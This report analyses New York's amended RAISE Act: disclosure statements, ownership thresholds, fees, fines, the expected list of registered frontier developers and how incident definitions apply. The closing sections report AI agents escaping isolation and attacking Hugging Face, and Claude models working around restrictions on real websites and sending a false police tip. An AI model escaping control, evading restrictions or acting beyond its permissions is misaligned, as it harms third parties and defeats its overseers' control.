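eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+) on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

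The companies did best on information sharing, the area that most directly measures disclosure, and worst on existential safety. A single overall grade does not show that difference. Information sharing accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, so the index partly measures transparency. In the other areas, the panel still had to rely heavily on what companies had published or written in answer to a survey. It could not inspect a laboratory or demand its records. eWEEK notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

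The index is more reliable when it assesses published text. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Readers can check this by comparing old and new versions of the companies' documents, and it fits the pattern Zhu found with a different method.

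### xAI's case for secrecy

Developers have argued that mandatory disclosure gives away trade secrets. The main test of that argument so far concerns another California law, AB 2013, which also took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used.

xAI sued the attorney general on 29 December 2025. It called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January it asked the court to block the law while the case continued. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its argument that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies develop and train their models.

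The company argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, violated the Fifth by taking its property without compensation, and was too vague to satisfy the right to due process, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports.

The trade-secret argument has some merit, because finding good training data takes time and money. If a summary named the supplier of a rare dataset, a rival could approach the same supplier. A rival would learn almost nothing from a summary that mentioned only "licensed scientific articles and public web pages". The state can point out that the law requires only a high-level summary, which leaves room for a description that general. But such a description would be of little use to customers or researchers who want to know what went into the model, because the details they need are often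 the ones a competitor could use.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data law (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He found that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Brittain, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). *When Courts Become the Regulator* (Mondaq, 2026) emphasizes that he did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). There was no sign of a decision by early December 2026.

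The same objection would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from their published documents and justify the cuts in general terms. But a company could also redact a passage that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

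## December 2025 to December 2026: New York's disclosure statement

New York requires developers covered by its law to identify themselves by filing a disclosure statement, whereas California leaves outsiders to work out which developers its law covers. New York's statute describes a form about companies and their owners, which a developer could complete without mentioning any AI model.

### How registration entered the act

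Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, expecting the legislature to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says she approved the act on condition of amendments, already agreed, that would bring it closer to California's law.

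Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amendments on 8 January 2026. His bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the text that Hochul had signed. The registration requirement is in section 1428 of the new text. The bill also moved the starting date from 90 days after the act became law to 1 January 2027, which gave the state time to set up an office. Hochul signed the bill on 27 March.

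The March text dropped a requirement for a yearly independent audit. A December 2025 article on the legal site Mondaq describes a duty to hire an outside auditor and publish a summary of the findings. A proposed successor would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, started in September as deputy director in charge of implementing the act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Other Department of Financial Services staff were already working on implementation, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), a staff report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. The department's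 acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said the office was building a process to examine companies' safety frameworks.

The registration portal opened on 10 November, about seven weeks before the deadline. Two days later, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that the portal required a login and that the state's announcement did not say which companies had registered. By early December there was no sign of a public copy of the form, a rule explaining it or a list of filers. The statute is therefore the best available guide to what developers must file, although the form may require more.

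### Names, addresses and three contacts

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of section 1428, requires a large developer to give:

- its identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main place of business and of each office it has in New York
- its larger owners, under rules that differ for private and publicly traded companies
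- the names and contact details of a first, second and third point of contact

The business names could help readers connect a product's brand to the legal entity behind it, if the registry lists every trading name. When privacy groups compared the data broker registries of four states, they had trouble with companies that had registered under different names in different states.

The addresses are less informative. A developer with headquarters in San Francisco, a sales office in Manhattan and a data centre in Texas would list the first two, so DIGIT could contact the company but would not know where it trains its models.

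The three contacts must answer inquiries about the act from DIGIT and other government bodies. Two backups are useful if an official needs to reach the company at night after an accident. But the act does not require any of the three to work on safety or have the authority to shut down a model.

Section 1428 does not require the statement to cover the developer's models, the compute used to train them, its revenue, its safety tests or its safety staff. A statement with only the required items would not show why the developer had to file it.

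DIGIT can add to the form, most simply by putting another question on it, because Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". That wording seems broad enough to allow new items, even if a developer objected that it only lets DIGIT settle the details of those already listed. Section 1429 gives DIGIT a firmer basis, since it allows the office to adopt rules and to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine describes these rulemaking powers as broad.

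A list of released models would be the easiest addition, because a developer must already publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model. A list of models still in training would be more useful to officials but harder to get. Companies could reasonably argue that the existence of an unreleased model is a trade secret, so DIGIT would probably have to keep that part of the form confidential.

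### When a developer has to file again

A statement is valid for at most two years. The developer must renew it sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or if the information in the statement changes materially.

A developer that files on 15 December 2026 must renew by 15 December 2028 if nothing changes. If it moves its headquarters in June 2027, it must renew then, and the two years presumably start again.

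The act does not define a material change or set a number of days for reporting one, though it does set a deadline in hours for reporting incidents. A new headquarters surely counts as a material change, but a fall in one investor's stake from 5.1% to 4.9% might not, even though it would move that investor from the list of current owners to the list of former ones.

The rule about transferring a model is odd because the statement doesn't have to name any models. If a developer sells one without reporting it, nothing in the earlier statement will alert DIGIT to the sale.

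The buyer may not have to register either, since buying a finished model does not make a company a frontier developer. Suppose Oxbow, the invented supermarket-owned developer from the first section, sells its only frontier model to a large hospital group. Oxbow has to renew its statement. The hospital group can apparently run the model in New York without filing anything, however high its revenue. But if the group bought Oxbow itself, Oxbow would still be a frontier developer, and the group's revenue would count towards the $500 million threshold.

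Unless DIGIT puts safety questions on the form, a developer does not have to renew its statement when it changes its safety practices, rewrites its safety framework or releases a much more capable model. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, would not have required a new statement.

A company that has just become a large developer also gets no grace period. If Larkfield, the smaller invented developer from the first section, passes the revenue threshold in 2027, it needs a statement on file on 1 January 2028, probably before its accountants have finalized its 2027 revenue. A company that expects to cross the threshold would be wise to file early.

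### Which owners a developer must name

The ownership rules are the most detailed part of section 1428, and they are much stricter for private companies.

| | Private or closely held developer | Publicly traded developer |
|---|---|---|
| Current owners | Everyone with 5% or more | Everyone with 50% or more |
| Former owners | Everyone who had 5% or more in the past five years | None |

Both rules concern beneficial owners, the people or entities that own an interest in the company even if it is held in someone else's name. If a bank holds 8% of a private developer on behalf of a billionaire, the developer should name the billionaire.

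Leaving aside joint holdings, at most 20 owners can each hold 5% of a company, and at most two can each hold 50%. Most publicly traded companies have no shareholder with a 50% stake, so many of them could leave this part of the form blank.

An investor can become a former owner without selling anything. Suppose it owns 6 million of a private company's 100 million shares, or 6%. If the company sells 50 million new shares to others, the investor's stake falls to 4%, and it moves to the list of former owners for five years. Officials could use that list to learn who financed a developer while it was training an older model, or whether an investor that worries them has recently reduced its stake.

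The rules overlap when a private developer has a publicly traded parent. Suppose the supermarket chain is publicly traded and owns 70% of Oxbow, while two investment funds own 15% each. The 5% rule applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, so it covers Oxbow. The 50% rule also applies, because the chain is publicly traded. Oxbow would name all three owners under the 5% rule but only the chain under the 50% rule. Naming all three would satisfy both rules.

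This matters less for a wholly owned subsidiary, because its parent is the only direct owner and passes either threshold. Several leading developers belong to large technology companies, so their ownership entries may list only a parent company already known to own them.

### Anthropic before and after its listing

Anthropic, which almost certainly counts as a large frontier developer, filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the voting arrangement in that filing. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company they own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

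As long as Anthropic is private, it must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one at any time in the previous five years. Its investors include Amazon and Google, so it would have to name either of them if either has held that much in that period. Anthropic needs a statement on file by 1 January 2027, so these rules will apply unless its shares start trading before it files.

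Once the shares trade publicly, the ownership threshold rises to 50%. The listing would probably count as a material change, and even if it didn't, the next renewal would use the higher threshold. An investor with 15% would then no longer appear in the current statement, though DIGIT would presumably still have the old one.

Whether Anthropic would still have to name an owner depends on the meaning of "interest", which the act does not define. If it means a portion of the company's equity, the co-founders' special share is negligible (one share in a billion would be 0.0000001%), and Anthropic could leave the ownership field empty unless some other investor held half the company. If it means voting power, the same share amounts to 50.1%, just above the threshold, and Anthropic would have to list the co-founders' company.

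Ordinary language supports the equity reading, since most people would take a 50% interest in a company to mean half of the company. The legislature could have written "voting power" if it had meant that, and it referred to control explicitly when it defined an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another.

Still, the case for counting votes seems stronger. Officials presumably want to know who can direct a developer, and the act refers to beneficial ownership, an established term in federal securities law. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, a beneficial owner is anyone with the power to vote a share or to decide whether to sell it, even if someone else receives the profits. New York has not formally adopted that definition. DIGIT could settle the question by adding a sentence to the form's instructions.

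The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a harder case under either reading. It elects most of Anthropic's board, but its trustees may not directly hold stock in the company, so a form about ownership could easily leave it out.

Securities law would make most of this public anyway. A company that sells shares to the public must publish a table of everyone who beneficially owns more than 5% of any class of its voting shares, along with the holdings of its directors and top executives. Anyone whose stake in a publicly traded company passes 5% must also file a public notice. The co-founders' single share is probably a class of its own, in which case its holder owns 100% of that class and belongs in the table.

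After the listing, anyone could learn more about Anthropic's owners from the SEC's website than DIGIT would learn from the disclosure statement, so the public loses little from New York's 50% rule. The 5% rule could reveal much more, because private companies generally do not have to publish a list of their owners. But the public would see that information only if DIGIT published it or released it on request.

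### Who files each document, when, and who may read it

The act creates other documents besides the disclosure statement and the filer list. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment sets a separate timetable and readership for each document.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | By 1 January 2027, then every two years or sooner | DIGIT; the public sees at least the filer's name |
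| Filer list | DIGIT | No date set | Anyone |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Always online; yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | On or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Unredacted originals | Any developer that redacts | Kept for five years | The developer; the act gives nobody else an express right |
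| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Authorized staff, and government bodies that DIGIT chooses |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | DIGIT, and government bodies that it chooses |
| Emergency notice | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
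| Incident report from the public | Anyone | At any time | DIGIT, which may choose whether to review it |
| Annual report | DIGIT | Every year from 2028 | The governor and certain legislators, at least |

A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. A developer that is slow to investigate could therefore report months after the event and still meet the deadline, unless it already had enough information to form that belief. Outsiders could not see when the developer had that information.

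DIGIT may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of New York's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option must send DIGIT copies of its incident reports at the same time as it sends them to the federal government.

*New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* describes the annual report as public. The act requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor and to legislative leaders and committee heads, but does not expressly require publication. Either way, the report will contain only anonymized and combined information about incidents and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

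### Requesting the documents that DIGIT holds

New York's Freedom of Information Law requires state agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless an exception applies. The RAISE Act adds an exception for incident reports. The exception seems to cover reports from the public as well as from developers, because both go to DIGIT under the same section.

The act also exempts reports on the catastrophic risks of internal use, but the clause appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to reports under section 1421, which deals with the documents that developers publish, while the duty to send DIGIT internal-use summaries is in section 1422. Someone seeking a summary could argue that the exemption does not cover it. A court would probably disagree, because under that reading the clause would protect nothing, and the act elsewhere requires DIGIT to accept these summaries in confidence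 and limit access to them.

DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The act does not limit the recipients to bodies in New York. In September 2026, Narayan proposed that New York share these documents with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

A report stays exempt from New York's public-records law after DIGIT passes it on, but that exemption doesn't apply in other states. If DIGIT sent a report to ten states, a journalist could request it from all ten, and each state would apply its own exceptions. DIGIT would need to check those states' laws before sharing a report, because release by one state could make it public everywhere.

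The act exempts two kinds of report from public access, but disclosure statements are not among them. It also bars DIGIT from including the three contacts in the filer list, which would be unnecessary if the list were meant to contain only company names. This suggests that DIGIT may publish the addresses and owners, though the act does not clearly require it to.

If DIGIT publishes only names, a reporter could request the rest of a statement. The department could still withhold parts of it under the Freedom of Information Law's general exceptions, which cover personal privacy and information whose disclosure would substantially injure a company's competitive position. It would have a good reason to withhold an employee's mobile number. A private developer would probably argue that its list of investors is commercially sensitive. That argument is weaker for investors that have already announced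 their stakes.

A requester would most likely get the business names and office addresses but have to fight for the list of owners. There is no sign that anyone has made such a request.

### Sharing the cost of DIGIT

Under section 1428, large developers pay the full cost of administering the act, including the office that supervises them. The Department of Financial Services divides this cost among them "in pro rata shares", much as it already charges banks and insurers for their supervision.

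The act does not specify what each company's share should be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and five companies have registered. If they paid equally, each would owe $1 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, and their combined revenue was $500 billion, a company with $1 billion would owe $10,000 and one with $300 billion would owe $3 million. The governor's September announcement gave no amounts.

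Under either method, an extra registrant would lower everyone else's bill unless it added a lot to DIGIT's costs. Registered companies therefore have a small financial reason to tell DIGIT about a competitor that should have registered. If five companies were each paying $1 million a year, a sixth would save each of them about $167,000 a year.

This arrangement also lets DIGIT hire more staff without taking money from schools or roads. The risk that the office will go easy on the companies that fund it seems modest, because the payments are compulsory and a developer cannot reduce its share by leaving New York unless it stops developing, deploying and operating frontier models there.

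### $1,000 a day

After giving notice and holding a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or to correct false information in one. A full year of fines totals $365,000. That is 0.073% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer, and 0.00073% for a company with $50 billion.

New York's daily fine is five times the $200 that California charges unregistered data brokers, but it applies to companies that are generally far larger. A company with a strong reason to stay off the list would not register just to avoid the fine.

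DIGIT can also demand an amount equal to any unpaid assessment fee. The text does not make clear whether this is the fee itself or a penalty on top of it. A developer that owes $1 million might therefore have to pay $1 million, with no penalty for paying late, or $2 million.

Another gap in the drafting could help a company contest a fine. The penalty clause applies to anyone who runs a "large frontier model" without a current statement, but the act never defines that term, although it defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The drafters presumably meant a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer, and a court would probably read it that way.

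The attorney general can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on how serious it is. DIGIT's daily fine would take 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to reach $1 million. The larger penalties apply when a large developer:

- fails to publish or transmit a document that the act requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own framework
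- fails to report an incident
- breaks its own safety framework

The second item does not cover a false list of owners, because such a list is not a statement about catastrophic risk or a safety framework. A missing disclosure statement might fall under the first item, but the text allows either reading. The attorney general could argue that a developer has to transmit the statement to DIGIT, and that section 1428 allows its own fines "in addition to any other penalty" under the act. The developer could answer that the act uses "file" for disclosure statements and "transmit" for internal-use summaries, and that the legislature set a separate, lower fine for failing to register. EconoTimes describes the two sets of powers as separate, with DIGIT handling certain disclosure and fee violations.

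The ban on operating without a current statement could hurt a developer far more than any of these fines, because a company that had to withdraw its models from New York would lose customers there at once. But section 1428 does not expressly authorize DIGIT to order a withdrawal. The attorney general would probably have to ask a court to order it, perhaps under the office's general power to stop businesses that repeatedly break the law.

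Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the Economic Justice Division of the attorney general's office, will lead the office's new enforcement unit, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). Hiring was still under way when Attorney General James announced the unit in November, according to EconoTimes. StateScoop reports that the unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots that respond to suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and intimate images made with AI. It will therefore have to divide its time between registration and these other subjects.

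Private citizens cannot sue a developer under the act, so enforcement depends on DIGIT and the attorney general. In September, James's office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, according to Spangler. An employee could tell investigators that a company has trained a model past 10^26 operations, which they would not learn from the registration form.

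## What New York's list will let outsiders verify

DIGIT's filer list may contain only company names. Someone who looks up a company there, such as a hospital choosing software or an investor considering buying shares, will want to know more than whether the company filed. The table lists five claims such a reader might make about a company on the list, from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Claim | Document that bears on it | Who can read the document | What could contradict the claim |
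|---|---|---|---|
| The company has filed | Filer list | Anyone | A fine from DIGIT for failing to file |
| It is who it says it is | Disclosure statement | DIGIT; the public may get parts of it | Securities filings, company registers, terms of service |
| It has a safety framework | The framework | Anyone, apart from redactions | A website that has none |
| It follows the framework | Transparency reports and internal-use risk summaries | Anyone for the reports; only officials for the summaries | Outside tests, employees' accounts, subpoenaed records |
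| Its models are safe | None | Nobody | Dangerous results in outside tests, or an accident |

### From a filed form to a safe model

The list practically settles the first claim, and a company that falsely tells customers it has registered will be easy to catch. The main risk is that the list will be out of date. Section 1428, in the New York State Senate's copy, requires DIGIT to list the developers "who have filed disclosure statements". That could include a developer whose statement expired months ago, and the section does not require the list to show dates. Vermont's registry of data brokers at least marks expired entries.

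To check a company's identity, an outsider has to compare its filing with records the company made for other purposes. A publicly traded American company lists its main subsidiaries in its annual report, and a chatbot's terms of service usually name the company that users are contracting with. If that company is not on New York's list, it may be an affiliate of one that is. Ownership is harder to check, because most private companies do not publish it, and the act does not require DIGIT to verify each statement.

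The list will help most with the third claim, because a listed company has in effect conceded that it is a large frontier developer and must have a framework. One person could probably visit every listed company's website in a day and check each framework for the ten required subjects. The same check would cover California, which has no list, because the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Judging the quality of a framework is harder, because the act requires a developer to describe its approach "in detail", and a company could argue that two vague paragraphs on a subject are enough.

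Outsiders cannot tell whether a model that a listed company released without a transparency report should have had one. The company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but not when it releases a smaller one. Neither the report nor the disclosure statement has to give the model's training compute. If the company releases a cheap, fast model without a report, it may have broken the law, or the model may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

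Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies should publish the training compute of every model, which they could do immediately because they already know it. Ritchie mainly wants to find out whether AI is improving because of bigger training runs or better methods, but the figures would also show which models need a transparency report.

Outsiders can check some of the promises in a company's framework much more easily than others. They can look on the company's website for test results it promised to publish before each release, but they cannot see whether it keeps unreleased model weights on secure machines. A large developer's transparency report must also summarize the steps it took under the framework, so a reader can look for promised steps that the report leaves out. The Midas Project used this method in its dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.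 The method can reveal a probable breach but cannot establish compliance, because the developer wrote both documents.

None of the documents can establish that a company's models are safe. A company could faithfully follow a weak framework, and the framework only has to cover catastrophic risk. That excludes an incident that seriously injured forty people and did little damage to property, as well as any harm from information that a user could easily have found elsewhere. Independent testers can show that a released model does something dangerous, but they cannot prove that it never will, and they usually cannot test unreleased models. A place on the list mostly shows that a company has trained a very large model and belongs to a business with high revenue. The state registers such companies because their models might be dangerous, so registration does not certify that the models are safe.

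### Who should be on the first list

Before the list is published, outsiders can write down which developers should appear on it. The hard part is estimating training compute. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* publishes Epoch AI's figures and describes how Epoch AI estimates compute when a developer has not reported it. If the size of the model and the amount of training data are public, researchers can count the operations. Otherwise they may work from the number of chips and the length of the training run, or infer the compute from the model's test scores.

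Suppose a laboratory discloses that it trained a model on 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 45 days. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so at full speed the run would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold. Real training runs are slower. At an average of 40% of full speed, the total would be 4.7 × 10^25, less than half the threshold. Even someone who knew exactly how many chips the laboratory used, and for how long, could therefore misjudge whether it had crossed the threshold.

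Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence. It expects the true figure to be within a factor of 3 of its "confident" estimates 90% of the time, with the factor rising to 10 for "likely" estimates and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its table of large models, which runs to mid-2025, gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The corresponding range is 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27, so the estimate is almost no help in deciding whether the model passed 10^26.

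The highest current estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data reported this on 2 December, along with the fact that the seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. None is from Anthropic, so all seven must have estimates of at least 1.5 × 10^26, unless Epoch AI has since lowered or withdrawn its figure for Claude Opus 4. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Ritchie found that almost none of the past year's leading models had even a rough figure, and that none of the figures for leading models came from the companies.

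California's SB 53 has the same compute and revenue tests as New York's law, so a company that publishes a framework to comply with SB 53 has in effect admitted that it meets both tests. Anthropic has published such a framework, and OpenAI has said that it complies with SB 53. For these two companies, this is better evidence that they meet the tests than any estimate of compute.

For registration in January 2027, the relevant revenue is from calendar year 2026. No company will have published its full accounts for that year by then, but this hardly matters for the companies most likely to register. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia each take in far more than $500 million a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic had revenue in the billions by 2025.

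| Developer | Public evidence on compute | 2026 revenue above $500 million | Expected on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, about 9.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | At least one of the seven highest estimates, or close to them | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | At least one of the seven highest estimates, or close to them | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26; Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Yes, with affiliates | Yes, possibly under another name |
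| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative); a framework for SB 53 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia | No model above 10^26 in the 2025 table | Yes | Doubtful |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | No model above 10^26 in the 2025 table | Yes | Doubtful |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | Unclear | Probably not |
| Safe Superintelligence | No estimate | Probably not | No |

The five developers marked "yes" are the same five whose AI chip use Epoch AI tracks, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This only mildly supports the prediction, because a company can use a huge number of chips to serve customers and run experiments without ever doing a training run above 10^26 operations.

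The doubtful cases are unclear mainly because the evidence is old. Alibaba used 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train Qwen-2.5 72B, which it released in September 2024. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. If the compute for Alibaba's largest training runs grew at that rate, it would have reached about 1.5 × 10^26 operations by September 2026, just above the threshold. American limits on chip exports may have kept it below the threshold.

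### What a missing name could mean

If DIGIT publishes a list in January with only four of the five expected names, the missing company has not necessarily broken the law. The act sets no deadline for updating the list, so a company that filed on 30 December might not appear for weeks. Delay is the quickest explanation to check, because a reporter could ask DIGIT whether it has a statement from the company.

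The company may also be listed under another name. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and Epoch AI calls the developer SpaceXAI in its list of datasets. The same list includes Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which are research divisions and may not match the legal entities that file. The act's definition of a "person" also includes a group of persons acting in concert, so companies in one corporate group might be able to file together. Annual reports and terms of service should usually show which filer is behind a brand. If DIGIT publishes each company's trading names, outsiders will be able to check this in seconds.

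Developers with low revenue can lawfully be absent from the list, and some very capable laboratories may be among them. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without a product to sell. Money from investors is not revenue, and an investor's own revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory or the two share an owner. To judge whether low revenue explains an absence, an outsider could look for customers, prices or a controlling shareholder, and consult the revenue estimates in Epoch AI's database of AI companies.

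Outsiders could learn almost nothing about a laboratory like this under the act. Suppose it trains a model with 10^27 operations and uses it only for its own research. Like Larkfield, the smaller invented developer from the first section, it has none of the duties that apply only to large developers, and it does not have to publish a transparency report because it has released nothing. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but it would not face the attorney general's penalties for failing to do so. From its absence from the list, outsiders could infer at most that it probably had less than $500 million in revenue.

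Outsiders will find it harder to rule out that a company is missing from the list because its current models took too little compute to train. A company's newest model may take less compute than an older one. Epoch AI concluded, for example, that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. A company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller. But section 1428 requires a statement only from a large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. A company that has retired its only frontier model and now runs only smaller ones could therefore legally stay off the list.

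The company could settle the matter by publishing its compute figures, but it could also lie about them. The act bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's own framework, and that ban may not cover false statements about compute.

The remaining lawful explanation is that the company has no relevant activity in New York. That is implausible for a company with a Manhattan office or paying customers in the state, but much harder to rule out for a foreign developer that gives its models away. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of many Qwen models. Suppose a New York bank downloads one that exceeds 10^26 operations and runs it on its own servers. The model would then be operating in New York, which is enough to bring it within the general scope of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. But registration depends on whether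 Alibaba itself develops, deploys or operates the model there.

The bank operates the model, but Alibaba may have deployed it. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for uses that include copying and modification. Posting weights online does that for anyone in the world, so New York could argue that Alibaba deployed the model partly in New York. Alibaba could answer that it posted the files elsewhere and did nothing in the state. New York has the better argument if Alibaba knows that New Yorkers download its models, but no court has decided the question. If Alibaba also sold New York customers access to the model over the internet, its defence would be much weaker.

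Outsiders can conclude that a company has probably broken the law only after ruling out all these explanations. That would take a day or two for Meta or OpenAI, because both are American companies with New York offices, enormous revenue and high compute estimates. For Alibaba, it might be impossible without the company's training records. DIGIT and the attorney general are better placed to get those records, and a fine or lawsuit would be the clearest public sign of a breach.

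### The attack on Hugging Face under New York's definition

Outsiders might hope that incident reports will fill some of the gaps left by the list. Two events of 2026 make a good test. Neither was reportable in New York, because the act was not yet in force, but its definition of a critical safety incident can be applied to them as if they had happened in January 2027. The definition covers four kinds of event:

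- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under certain further conditions

According to Narayan, most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased research model. An unreleased model can still be a frontier model, because the definition depends only on how the developer trained it. Outsiders cannot confirm that training this one took more than 10^26 operations, but it seems likely given the high estimates of training compute for OpenAI's released models.

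There is no public sign that the attack killed or injured anyone. That rules out the first kind of event, even if the agents reached model weights stored at Hugging Face. It also rules out the third, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of the agents for a time.

The second kind requires a catastrophic risk to materialize. The agents' behaviour fits the act's definition of such a risk quite well, because the definition includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the risk must also reach the act's threshold of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Property can be intangible, so stolen or corrupted data would count, but a fall in a company's share price would not. Nothing public suggests damage on that scale.

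Only the fourth kind has a real chance of applying, and it has several parts. One is that the model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". The agents found an unintended way to communicate, but doing something forbidden is not necessarily deceptive. Disguising their messages or giving OpenAI's staff false accounts of their work would be deception, while merely using a channel that OpenAI had forgotten to close probably would not. Tricking Hugging Face would not count either, because the developer has to be the one deceived.

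The purpose of the deception must be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Keeping the agents apart was a control, and the agents defeated it, so this requirement would be easy to meet if there was deception.

The behaviour must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception probably would not protect OpenAI, even though the agents were in an evaluation and OpenAI had switched off their usual safeguards. "This behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking.

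Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A group of agents that escapes isolation and attacks a real company seems to do that. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own use of its models as well as their release, so OpenAI would have a weak objection if it argued that a test without safeguards reveals little about the products it sells.

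Whether a report would be due therefore depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI. On Narayan's account, it probably would not be, which fits Pho's reporting that California's similar law did not cover the attack. A cautious company might file one anyway.

If OpenAI filed a report, the public would not see it, because the act exempts incident reports from the public-records law. The report would only have to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If OpenAI decided that the event did not qualify, DIGIT might still learn of it from an internal-use risk summary, which is also confidential. Hugging Face could report the attack itself, but DIGIT would not have to review that report. The public could learn most of what it knows about the attack without the act, because OpenAI published its own account.

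### Claude's actions on real websites

The second event is easier to decide. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam.

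The Haiku model may also fall outside the act's definition of a "frontier model." Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller, cheaper models, and one of them could easily have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If so, the act would not require a report about the police tip, whatever the model had done.

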